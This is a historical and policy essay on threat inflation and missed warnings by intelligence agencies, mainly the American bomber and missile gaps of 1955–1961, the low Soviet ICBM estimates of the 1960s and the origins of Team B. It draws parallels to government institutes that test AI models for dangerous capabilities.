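# Threat inflation by security and intelligence agencies as a precedent for government AI institutes

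## What threat inflation is and how to recognise it

Threat inflation is the presentation of a threat as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence available at the time supports. Writers on foreign policy use the term mainly for governments and their intelligence agencies, and the two standard cases are American claims about Soviet missiles around 1960 and Iraqi weapons in 2002. Agencies also make the opposite error, a missed warning, when they fail to foresee or report a real threat, or report it too weakly to prompt anyone to act. The usual example is the attacks of 11 September 2001. It makes sense to study the two failures together, because an agency that tries harder to avoid false alarms will miss more real threats unless it also gets better at its work. Government institutes that test AI models are a newer kind of agency, and they can fail in both ways too.

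### Judging by what people knew at the time

Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, a collection of essays on the years after the 2001 attacks, describe threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern beyond "the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". They add that many scholars, including several of their own contributors, find this definition imperfect. The word "attempt" implies that inflation is deliberate, but often it isn't. *The Damocles Delusion* reports survey experiments in which a sense of power made people think more intuitively and see bigger threats. It also finds that Russian elites who felt their country's power rising in 2020 were more likely to find NATO and Ukraine threatening. All of these people may have been sincere. If inflation is defined by whether the evidence justifies the level of concern,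 motive can be treated as a separate question.

Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, gives four signs that are easier to apply, any one of which is enough to distinguish inflation from "ordinary conservatism": (1) claims go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible; (2) claims assume the worst case on a series of largely unrelated factual questions; (3) officials hold alarming evidence to a lower standard than reassuring evidence; or (4) the reasoning is circular, as when the Bush administration cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions. The second sign is probably the most telling, because even a pessimist looking at ambiguous evidence on ten separate questions should be reassured on one or two.

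Realists, whose theory of international relations starts from states' uncertainty about one another, doubt that anyone can apply such tests. As Thrall and Cramer summarise the view, leaders cannot know a rival's intentions, so they sensibly attend to the worst case, and usually nobody can say which estimates were implausible at the time. This is a strong objection to judging estimates by the outcome, but a much weaker one to comparing documents. Once the archives open, a historian can compare the evidence an agency had with what its analysts wrote, and what they wrote with what a minister told the public, without knowing the outcome.

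The fear of a German atomic bomb was an enormously expensive false alarm, but it was not threat inflation. Albert Einstein, Leo Szilard and others urged the United States to build the weapon because they thought Germany was building one, but Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* is suspicious of such races, yet it concludes that the scientists were right to press ahead in 1942, given how little they could know.

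### Three places where a threat can grow

Sources, analysts, and the officials who use analysts' estimates in public can all exaggerate a threat. Sources may have their own reasons for doing so. Kaufmann writes that before the 2003 Iraq war, Washington paid for reports from defectors linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that stood to gain from Saddam Hussein's fall, although analysts repeatedly objected that such people could not be considered reliable.

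Analysts may add a safety margin of their own. According to Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Cold War analysts at times leaned towards the most plausible worst case out of prudence, because they believed that an underestimate could bring disaster while an overestimate would bring only "over insurance". A worst-case estimate, which gives a figure for the most dangerous plausible outcome, is legitimate so long as readers know that this outcome is not the most likely one. Garthoff complains that nobody directly asked whether American policy should be based on the worst case or the most likely one.

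Officials can inflate a sound estimate by leaving things out. Lord Butler's inquiry into British intelligence on Iraq found that the government's public dossier may have left an impression of "fuller and firmer intelligence than was the case" (RFE/RL, 2004). Politicization means bending analysis, or choosing among analyses, to suit a policy or its makers. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), a think-tank paper on the Iraq war, argues that policymakers press for firmer findings because cautious, conditional ones don't help them win a public debate. It also warns against treating analysts as stoic truth-seekers, since they have biases too.

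Who has to change depends on who introduced the exaggeration, and accounts of Iraq conflict on this. Kaufmann, writing before most of the official inquiries had reported, blamed the errors on officials who picked the assessments that suited them, and cleared the agencies of mistakes. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 briefing for Congress, found that the agencies had failed to flag how uncertain their evidence was. The later account is better supported on the estimate itself, but it does not clear the officials, who could still have overstated an estimate that already overstated its evidence.

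### How an estimate is made

Judging a foreign threat means assessing both an adversary's capability, such as how many bombers it has and how far they fly, and its leaders' intentions for using it. Cameras and radar can detect bombers, but intentions are known to only a few people and can change quickly, so analysts are always tempted to infer intentions from capability. Garthoff recounts that in April 1950 the CIA judged that even 200 atomic bombs, the stock it expected the Soviet Union to have by mid-1954, would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. All the military intelligence offices and the State Department's dissented, and within about two months the CIA gave way under pressure. In those years the agencies also issued worst-case papers on the Soviet ability to attack the West, without addressing how likely war was. These papers usually looked eighteen months to two years ahead,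 and the agencies kept moving the dangerous date later as it approached.

American agencies settle such questions most formally in a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgment on a subject. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, a senior civilian or military official or the chair of a congressional committee can request one. The request must be authorised by the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all the agencies, a role the head of the CIA filled until 2005. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts and outside experts under the director, circulates terms of reference that set the questions and divide up the drafting. One or more analysts write a draft. Senior officials from all the agencies then go through it together, a stage called coordination that can take a long time, and the agency heads and the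 director approve the result. An agency that still disagrees can record a dissent in the text or in a footnote. The estimate goes to the president, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees.

A CIA description of the process includes two safeguards directly relevant to threat inflation. Policymakers stay out of the analysis and coordination, and any agency may dissent from any part. Kent (1975), the historian who ran the drafting office for much of the early Cold War, also lists a post-mortem to identify gaps in the intelligence.

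One weakness of the procedure is that an estimate covers only foreign developments and does not compare them with American strength, which can make a threat look bigger. The Congressional Research Service describes a case from late 1990, when intelligence assessments (not a formal estimate) led senators to expect that a war with Iraq would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Several voted against the war largely for that reason. The ground fighting lasted days, and a former staff member complained that the senators' committee had never received an assessment of American forces or heard about the stealth aircraft. In this case the overstated threat was an argument for staying out of a war, so threat inflation does not always serve hawks.

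Senior intelligence officials who reviewed the Iraq work in 2004 found that drafting estimates consisted mainly of compiling judgments from earlier papers. That invites layering, in which analysts build a new judgment on earlier ones without carrying their uncertainty forward. Dissent also requires someone willing to sign it, and Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that a campaign of firings and withdrawn security clearances is teaching American intelligence staff to keep quiet.

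### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose an analyst gives an attack the probability p. A false alarm costs F, in wasted money and effort, and a miss costs M. If the analyst warns, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − p) × F. If the analyst stays silent, it is p × M. Warning is therefore the cheaper course when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent.

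*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004), a paper on weather warnings, assigns costs to the events in Aesop's fable. When the boy shouts, six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, for a total of $60. If they ignore a real wolf, it kills three sheep worth $200 each, for a total of $600. Because $60 is 10 percent of $600, the boy should shout once the chance of a wolf reaches 10 percent. Even if he is always honest, nine in ten of the shouts he gives at exactly that probability will be false alarms.

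At most nine in ten of his shouts will be false, because he also shouts when the evidence is stronger. If his probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent and he shouted at everything above 10 percent, 45 percent of his shouts would be false. Grave threats are mostly rare, though, so in practice most of his probabilities are low and the false share is higher than that.

Inflation begins when an analyst who puts the chance of an attack at 10 percent reports it as "likely". It would be accurate to say that the attack is improbable but still worth preparing for. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, argue that analysts should supply the probability and elected leaders should decide how much a miss would matter. They apply this to Vice President Dick Cheney's reported view that even a 1 percent chance of missing Iraqi weapons was intolerable.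 A leader may hold that view and defend it in public, which amounts to saying that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, but may not press the analysts for a higher number. Vague language blurs this division. Tetlock and Mellers point out that a reader cannot tell whether "quite possible" means one chance in ten or seven in ten, and an official who wants the higher number will read it that way.

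Analysts have an understandable reason to overstate threats, because audiences tire of false alarms. Roulston and Smith modelled villagers who respond less often as false alarms mount. In the simplest version, where precautions are a small burden, this effect raises the best threshold for issuing a warning from a probability near zero to about 58 percent, close to the 60 percent that Britain's weather service then used for early warnings of severe weather. But a higher threshold means more missed threats, and an analyst who fears both missing a threat and being ignored may prefer to keep warning early and call the danger likely. Roulston and Smith propose publishing the probability itself.

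The formula's result also depends on the values chosen for M and F. Nobody can put a reliable figure on the harm from a surprise attack, so anyone can justify an alarm by making M large enough. F tends to be set too low. Garthoff notes that analysts rarely considered how American reactions to a feared Soviet build-up might help to bring one about. Where that happened, the overestimate added to the threat it was meant to guard against.

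### Telling bias from caution

A string of false alarms does not prove bias, since a careful agency facing rare but catastrophic threats would also produce one. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, separates an agency's accuracy, which is how well it tells a threat from noise, from its threshold, which is how much evidence it needs before it warns. Two equally accurate agencies can have very different records if their thresholds differ. Thresholds can also move after a disaster. In May 1987 the crew of the USS Stark judged an Iraqi jet not to be hostile, and its missiles killed 37 sailors. Fourteen months later, in the same waters, the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. McClelland thinks the first error probably made commanders readier to fire. Two incidents cannot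 establish that, but he also cites experiments in which people shift their thresholds when the consequences of error change.

Many errors that lean the same way are better evidence of threat inflation than a single error. Tetlock and Mellers propose that agencies put numbers on their forecasts and check them in bulk. Events that analysts rate at 80 percent should happen about 80 percent of the time. A single failure is weak evidence, because one in ten forecasts made at 90 percent should turn out wrong. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) points out that predictions can be self-defeating, which is a problem for even a good tally. If a warning leads a government to act and the enemy calls off the attack, the warning may be recorded as a false alarm.

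American estimates of Soviet forces in the 1950s look mixed by this test. Garthoff lists overestimates of submarines, aircraft carriers and all-weather fighters alongside underestimates of ground troops, medium bombers and military spending. The two errors that alarmed the public, about heavy bombers and then missiles, were both overestimates. The bias may have been less in the analysis as a whole than in which estimates got public attention.

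Errors are more suspicious when they follow an agency's interest. The Air Force, whose budget was at stake, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, and the Army and Navy gave the lowest. The Army and Navy were much nearer the truth, but this does not show that they were disinterested, because they competed with the Air Force for money and a low figure suited them too.

Dropped caveats are the clearest evidence, because they can be found without knowing how things turned out. Kaufmann counts forty caveats or dissents that the Bush administration kept secret when it released part of its estimate on Iraq in October 2002. Ignored dissents are harder to judge, because dissenters are sometimes more alarmed than the agency, as they were over the 200 atomic bombs in 1950, and the agency may have good reasons to overrule them. A dissent counts against the agency if readers never saw it or nobody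 answered its argument.

These signs also apply to understatement. An analyst who privately puts the chance of an attack at 10 percent but writes "no evidence of an attack" has dropped a caveat, just as one who writes "likely" has. McClelland suspects that analysts who warn about weapons programmes learned caution from Iraq, and may now be too cautious.

### What an AI institute does

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. The American one, CAISI (CAISSI since 2026), belongs to the Commerce Department, and the British one is the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI. Their staff set a model tasks, try to draw out the most it can do (called elicitation), and report the results to officials and sometimes to the public. Most of this work measures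 capability. Weak elicitation can make a model seem less capable than it is, while officials can overstate the threat by presenting success in an artificial test as a real-world danger. AI policy is also becoming institutionally tied to intelligence. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton took over the White House's AI portfolio in October 2026, so the official who signs off intelligence estimates now also leads on AI policy.

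## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1955–1961

Between 1955 and 1961, American intelligence agencies twice forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range nuclear weapons than it went on to build. The first forecasts covered heavy bombers, which could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and the later ones covered intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Politicians and journalists called the supposed Soviet leads the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap". The US government has since published many of the estimates with their dissents, and later analysis established how many weapons the Soviet Union had. This makes it unusually easy to check how wrong each agency was and what evidence it had.

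### The bomber gap

*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection by Bird and Bird, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that explains the origin of the bomber forecasts. At an air show in Moscow on 13 July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison jet bombers flying past. Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed. It then estimated future production from the floor space of the Moscow factory, assuming that the factory ran two shifts, that output would speed up with practice and that a second factory would follow. Garthoff writes that between 1955 and 1957 the projections reached 700 to 800 heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 fitted out as tankers to refuel other aircraft.

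Analysts in the CIA's economic division found the error by studying the numbers painted on the bombers' tails. The Air Force believed that the factory built Bisons in batches of ten. Photographs showed tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29, which suggested that the batches were of five and that output was about half what the Air Force had assumed. Air Force officers replied, fairly, that the sample was too small to prove it. The two sides were still deadlocked when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The agencies then dropped the high bomber figures, since Moscow now seemed to be concentrating on missiles.

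American targeting studies had found that an attack on U.S. air bases and cities would take about 500 bombers, and analysts continued to assume that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to make one. Kaplan argues that after Sputnik, Air Force intelligence kept the number 500 but applied it to missiles instead of bombers.

### The missile estimates against the outcome

In estimates issued from October 1954 to March 1957, before Sputnik, the agencies expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which Garthoff judges nearly right. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested its first ICBM, the SS-6, and the same type of rocket carried Sputnik. By December the agencies were forecasting 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, when the Soviet Union actually had four. (Kaplan gives later dates for the forecast of 500.)

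The table compares the main forecasts with the outcome, using figures from Garthoff and from an internal CIA history that Bird and Bird reprint. From 1960 the agencies counted launchers ready for use, because a missile in storage is no threat without one. A dash means these accounts give no separate figure.

| Date of estimate | Forecast for | CIA or majority | Air Force | Army and Navy | Actual |
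|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1959 | 100 | – | – | 4 at most |
| December 1957 | mid-1961 | up to 500 | – | – | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | low end of range | 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1961 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
| December 1960 | mid-1964 | – | up to 950 | – | 209 |
| June 1961 | mid-1964 | 200–400 | 850 | 150–300 | 209 |
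| September 1961 | mid-1963 | 75–125 | 250 | – | 91 |

The August 1960 figures for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The 209 is the level the Soviet force settled at in the mid-1960s. In June 1961 the Air Force also forecast 1,450 launchers by mid-1966, a total the Soviet Union reached in 1971.

Every figure in the table from before June 1961 is too high, including the Army's and the Navy's. These errors are weaker evidence of bias than the same number of independent errors would be, because they all rested on the assumption that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 in large numbers. It deployed only four. The SS-6 was a good rocket but impractical as a weapon, because its fuel had to stay extremely cold, so crews could not leave it in the missile for long, and each site needed a lot of supporting equipment. American analysts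 later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to build very few and wait for a smaller successor. Nobody in Washington knew of this decision at the time.

### Did each service see what suited its budget?

In August 1960 the agencies could not agree on a forecast, so they drew up three possible Soviet programmes. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the text of the estimate, records their positions. The head of the CIA chose the programme that reached 400 launchers by mid-1963, the Air Force the one that reached 700, and the Army and Navy the one that reached 200. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the Joint Staff took positions between the CIA and the Air Force, nearer to the Air Force for the period up to 1961.

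Among the armed services, this is the order one would expect from their competition for money, because the Air Force would own any new American ICBMs, while the Navy had its own missile submarines to pay for. The internal CIA history counts 36 dissenting footnotes in the August estimate and observes that they supported the services' short-term interests.

Budgetary interest doesn't explain the State Department's position, however. It had no missiles to buy, yet its analysts came out close to the Air Force. The Navy was closer to the truth, partly for a bad reason. According to Kaplan, its intelligence chief had worked on the American atomic bomb and could hardly believe that Soviet scientists were capable of such things. He kept doubting the Soviet atomic bomb for years after its first test. The Air Force did have a budgetary interest, but it also disagreed with the other agencies about Soviet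 aims. Its dissents argued that Soviet leaders wanted enough superiority to impose their will on the United States or destroy it, whereas the other agencies thought they mainly wanted to deter an attack.

Self-interest better explains what the Air Force did once the evidence began to go against it. Early in 1960 it briefed other agencies from its own list of suspected missile sites without handing over the data. Colonel Earl McFarland, an Air Force officer who chaired the interagency missile committee, had to make a formal request to his own service for it. That spring a working group reviewed about 95 suspected sites and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which flew the Air Force's nuclear bombers, insisted that the missiles were there but hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries, a claim that no search could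 have refuted.

Individual officers could depart from their service's view. The permanent group that took over the search had an Air Force chairman, and its members included an analyst from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The analyst recalls in the NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* that the members managed to put their agencies' positions aside.

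### Why the numbers were so high

For most of the 1950s, American agencies had no agents with access to the Soviet missile programme, and foreigners could not travel in most of the country. The agencies learned enough about test flights from radar in Turkey and other sensors to know that the missile worked, how far it flew and roughly what it carried. They knew almost nothing about how many the factories were making. Sherman Kent, who ran the drafting of estimates, admitted in a briefing note drafted in February 1961 that the evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary that his office would have preferred to give no numbers. It gave them because the ICBM was the one threat the United States could not counter. The note survives in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

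According to the August 1960 estimate, its figures for Soviet missiles were based partly on Soviet strategic ideas, Soviet production habits and the analysts' own sense of the programme's pace. The analysts had also calculated how many missiles it would take to cripple American bomber bases, but they warned that the answer changed too much with the assumptions to be a reliable guide to Soviet plans.

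On 5 February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. A CIA paper that June accepted this as fact.

The hardest problem was how to interpret a lack of evidence. CIA analysts reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of missile sites did not mean there were none, which was sensible while American spy planes had photographed so little of the Soviet Union. But the same analysts had estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and they saw no sign of such an effort. That was much stronger evidence against a large force, because construction on that scale should have been hard to miss. The Army made this argument in its dissent of August 1960, saying that the other agencies overestimated because they dismissed negative evidence as insufficient.

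Soviet missile tests produced the same disagreement. By the summer of 1958 the CIA had detected only six ICBM tests, and then the tests stopped for a long time. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the Soviet engineers had run into trouble. The Air Force thought they had finished testing and were already deploying missiles. Colonel Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, concluded that the CIA was missing tests. Convair reckoned that a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready, so six were too few for the Soviets to have 500 missiles by 1961 or 1962. McFarland's committee searched for missed tests and found none. It suggested that Lanphier's informants had been counting shorter-range missiles too.

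A panel of outside missile experts came closer to the truth in August 1959. It had expected 20 to 30 more tests by July but there had been only 15, so it concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate", not a crash effort. Yet it barely changed its estimate of the force's size, and still thought that 400 to 500 missiles could be operational by late 1962.

Garthoff names two main causes, poor information and assumptions that leaned towards the worst case. The agencies tried to move away from such assumptions. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress early in 1960 that earlier figures had described what the Soviet Union could theoretically do, while the new ones described what it probably would do. The change was an improvement in principle, but it made little difference, because the new "probable"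 forecast for mid-1961 was still at least 35 times too high.

Analysts overestimated the Soviet weapons that could reach the United States but underestimated those aimed at Europe, so they were not simply inflating everything Soviet. In February 1960 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to stop at about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could hit Western Europe but not the United States. It built 709. They had also expected Soviet medium bombers to level off at about 700, but by 1960 there were more than twice as many. Garthoff blames a habit of assuming that Soviet planners shared American priorities. The Soviet government saw the American and allied nuclear forces stationed around its borders as an urgent problem.

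### The British estimates

British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence as the Americans and came closer to the truth about the Soviet ICBM. They were poor at estimating medium-range missiles, the ones that could reach Britain. *Living in the shadow* (O'Daly, 2016), a doctoral thesis based on British archives, finds that no "missile gap" mentality took hold in London and that British figures for Soviet bombers were not inflated either. By 1959 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which draws up Britain's agreed assessments, had a report that Moscow was slowing its ICBM programme to give priority to space rockets. The report was right about the slowdown, though perhaps not about the reason for it.

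This is about as close as history comes to competitive analysis, in which a second team gets the same evidence to see whether it reaches another conclusion. The British did reach another conclusion, so the evidence had not forced the American one. But the two teams also had different things at stake. The Soviet ICBM was built to reach America, so the British had less reason to assume the worst about it.

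British officials also worried that a service's interests could bias its estimates, but toward understating the threat. In 1960 Field Marshal Sir Gerald Templer, reviewing military intelligence, wrote that no air force could be dispassionate about rockets that threatened its reason for existing. O'Daly takes him to mean that the Royal Air Force would play down the Soviet missile threat to prolong the life of its bombers. The Air Ministry rejected the charge. The US Air Force, which was buying missiles as well as bombers, was suspected of exaggerating the threat. Knowing that an agency has an interest therefore helps little in judging its estimates unless one also knows which answer would serve that interest.

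### How the photographs settled it

The U-2, a spy plane that flew at about 80,000 feet, began crossing the Soviet Union in 1956. It photographed both missile test centres but few of the places where operational missiles might be. Under pressure from Soviet protests, President Dwight Eisenhower grounded it for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. On 1 May 1960 a U-2 set out to photograph Tyuratam and two suspected missile bases further north. Soviet forces shot it down and captured the pilot, Gary Powers, which ended the flights.

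In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights, though they were less sharp. The photographs did not immediately settle whether the Soviet Union had a large missile force, because ruling one out meant searching nearly everywhere it might be. In October a second-generation missile blew up on its launch pad at Tyuratam. Analysts slowly worked out from flights into the area and agents' reports that a new Soviet ICBM was on the way, which made it easier to believe that the Soviet Union had never meant to rely on the SS-6.

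In the spring of 1961 Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer, began meeting British and American officers. He told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force was practically non-existent, though it would eventually be large. The agencies did not accept this on his word alone. Their June estimate cut the figures but left open whether they had found so few sites because the force was small or because they had not looked in the right places.

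Satellite photographs from June and July 1961 identified two ICBM bases under construction, which showed analysts what a base looked like. Many of the other suspected sites turned out not to be ICBM bases. The agencies' new estimate of 21 September, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the current force at 10 to 25 launchers. The agencies had good coverage of only a little more than half of the most likely areas, and the upper figure allowed for bases they had missed, but it was still too high. The Air Force dissented and put the current force at about 50.

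The forecasts improved quickly with better evidence. In September 1961 the majority expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and there were 91. The October 1963 estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), gave 205 to 235 for mid-1964, and the force levelled off at 209. That range includes 20 to 25 launchers at the test centre, but the forecast is very close with or without them. The task was much easier than in 1957, because the agencies were forecasting less than a year ahead and satellites had already photographed the bases.

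### The 1960 election and the American build-up

Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force who hoped to become president, took up Lanphier's claims in 1958 and told Eisenhower that his own intelligence officials were misleading him. Eisenhower had already asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. The aide reported that the forecasts had assumed a second Bison factory that never appeared, so Eisenhower felt safe in resisting a second scare. But he could not explain why, because his best evidence came from the U-2 and the radar in Turkey, which were both secret from Congress. Symington and most other Democrats had heard only the Air Force's numbers, and Eisenhower's calm looked like negligence to them. When the official forecast fell in early 1960, senators demanded to know why the basis for it had changed.

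Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 campaign. Day's *Of myths and missiles* cites a letter showing that he received a detailed intelligence briefing on the gap during the campaign. This does not prove that he knew the charge was false. The NSA analyst thinks Kennedy was only repeating the official estimates, and the numbers give this view some support. In August 1960 the CIA favoured an estimate of 150 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, while the United States had planned in 1957 to have 65 Atlas missiles ready in 1961. Anyone who believed the estimate therefore had grounds to believe in a gap. The gap actually favoured the United States by 1961, and probably from 1959.

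The alarm also affected American weapons programmes. Bird and Bird write that the Soviet successes of 1957 led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once, and RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the missile gap set patterns in the arms race that outlasted the Cold War. According to Gresham, a popular military historian, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted to match the new American missile force to the Soviet one and so depended on inflated figures, while Strategic Air Command pressed for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles. The United States built about a tenth of that number. The scare cannot account for all of those, because the agencies had corrected the estimate before the first Minuteman entered service. By then the programme was well under way, and its supporters had other arguments for it.

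### "They did not cause it"

In 1968 Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, wrote a defence of the agencies for the CIA's director to use. He wrote that the estimates "contributed to the 'missile gap' crisis, but they did not cause it". He blamed the shock of Soviet missile and space launches, and public comparisons between what the Soviet Union might build and what the United States planned to build. He argued that intelligence officials made no such comparisons and did not publish their estimates.

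He was right that Sputnik would have frightened Americans whatever the agencies wrote. He was also candid in conceding that the estimates had "grossly overestimated" the Soviet force. His claim about comparisons is weaker. In the August 1960 estimate, the agencies gave dates by which the two larger Soviet programmes could threaten, and then severely damage, American bomber bases. That was a judgment about American weakness as much as Soviet strength, and the public argument was about the same comparison. Secrecy is also a weak defence, because the CIA's director presented the February 1960 figures to the Senate himself, and selective leaks gave the public the more alarming half of a divided estimate.

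The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, a short account on the agency's website, calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". That is too generous to the estimate of December 1957. Nobody had evidence for 500 missiles, and the number probably came from a calculation about bombers, so the estimate inflated the threat, judged by what analysts knew at the time. The 1960 estimates are harder to judge. Their central figures also went well beyond the evidence, but the drafters wrote that the direct evidence was insufficient, described their later figures as highly tentative and printed the Army's and Navy's objections. A careful reader could have seen how little evidence supported the figures, but senators and voters never had the chance to read the estimates carefully.

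### The CIA moves into military estimates

When the scare began, the CIA had little authority to study Soviet forces. Government directives assigned military intelligence to the armed services, and the agency's economists worked on the bomber question only because their job was to estimate the cost of Soviet defence. The CIA had a stronger claim to study missiles. In April 1960 it brought about 30 analysts together in a Guided Missile Task Force, its first combined effort on the subject. Edward Proctor, who had led the work on the Bison tail numbers, headed the task force.

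The CIA also checked the services' estimates of Soviet troop numbers. In January 1960 Khrushchev said that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 members, while the American estimate was 4,325,000. CIA analysts made each service justify its share of the American total, and in many cases the services could not. By May all the agencies had agreed that Khrushchev's figure was substantially correct. Only detailed checking could have shown that he was telling the truth about his troops but had lied about his missiles.

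By the early 1960s, new directives had widened the CIA's role to include a full part in estimating Soviet forces. With McNamara's approval, it also helped produce the Pentagon's own projections, which looked about ten years ahead. The military services were no longer the only source of analysis on the threats that justified their budgets. The forecasts were still unreliable, and later in the decade the agencies underestimated the growth of the same Soviet missile force.

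## Low estimates of the 1960s and the outside panel of 1976

After the missile gap, American agencies made the opposite mistake, and for most of the 1960s they forecast far fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union went on to build. Critics of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow, blamed this on complacency, and in 1976 the CIA let outside experts review its evidence. The best-known panel, Team B, concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. It was right that the forecasts of the 1960s had been too low, but most of its own warnings about Soviet weapons were mistaken.

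### The forecasts that fell short

In October 1964 the agencies judged, without dissent, that the Soviet Union would not try to match the United States in the total number of its long-range missiles and bombers. They repeated this judgment for four years. The United States had already decided to build more than 1,000 ICBMs, and the Soviet Union overtook it in ICBMs in 1969. The table compares the agencies' longer-range forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers with the actual numbers, using figures from Garthoff.

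| Date of estimate | Forecast for | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | mid-1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

Even the top of every range was too low. Budgets can't explain this, because the Air Force, which forecast 600 to 900 for 1970 in its 1964 dissent, was also too low. The agencies were much more accurate about current numbers and in forecasts a year or two ahead.

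The long-range errors came mainly from an assumption about Soviet aims. The 1965 estimate assumed that Moscow wanted "a satisfactory deterrent", for which a few hundred well-protected missiles would be enough. The next year's estimate added that Soviet leaders would not want to provoke a larger American build-up. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, since the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack and had still bought more than 1,000 missiles. The assumption was reasonable in 1964, when the Soviet Union had only about 200 launchers. By mid-1967 it had nearly 700 and the number was rising fast, which made the assumption much harder to justify.

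Embarrassment over the missile gap may have made analysts reluctant to forecast high numbers of long-range missiles again, but in the late 1960s they still forecast that the Soviet Union might deploy up to 7,000 launchers for interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles. The Soviet Union had deployed interceptors only around Moscow when it and the United States agreed to limit them, eventually to 100 launchers each.

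### Wohlstetter's challenge

In 1974, Albert Wohlstetter, a leading specialist on nuclear weapons, compared the forecasts with the outcomes. According to *Team B* (Pipes, 1986), he found that the agencies had persistently underestimated the Soviet nuclear threat, although the public remembered the missile gap and thought they exaggerated it.

The ICBM figures support Wohlstetter, but the agencies did not underestimate every Soviet weapon. The interceptors were one exception. The agencies also expected the Soviet Union to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile well before it did. In 1972 they forecast a new heavy bomber for 1978, but it arrived in 1988.

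Counting missiles was also becoming a poor way to compare the two sides. The United States stopped adding launchers in 1967 because fitting each missile with several warheads was a better way to increase its striking power. In 1980 it still had about 9,200 long-range warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000. The agencies had badly underestimated the Soviet missile force, but this did not mean the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States.

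### How the CIA came to accept a second team

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board was a group of executives, retired officers and other prominent outsiders who reviewed intelligence for the White House. In August 1975 its chairman, Admiral George Anderson, proposed a competitive analysis to President Gerald Ford. William Colby, who then ran the CIA, resisted and had current and former staff review the agency's record instead. According to the board's executive secretary, whom Pipes quotes, their review was so damning that Colby's successor, George Bush, had to accept the proposal. Bush agreed in June 1976.

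Of the three outside panels, one studied Soviet air defences, one the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and one Soviet strategic objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia and a critic of détente, led the last panel, which is the one most writers mean by "Team B". He chose two members from a CIA list and brought in seven others, including Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, and General Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency.

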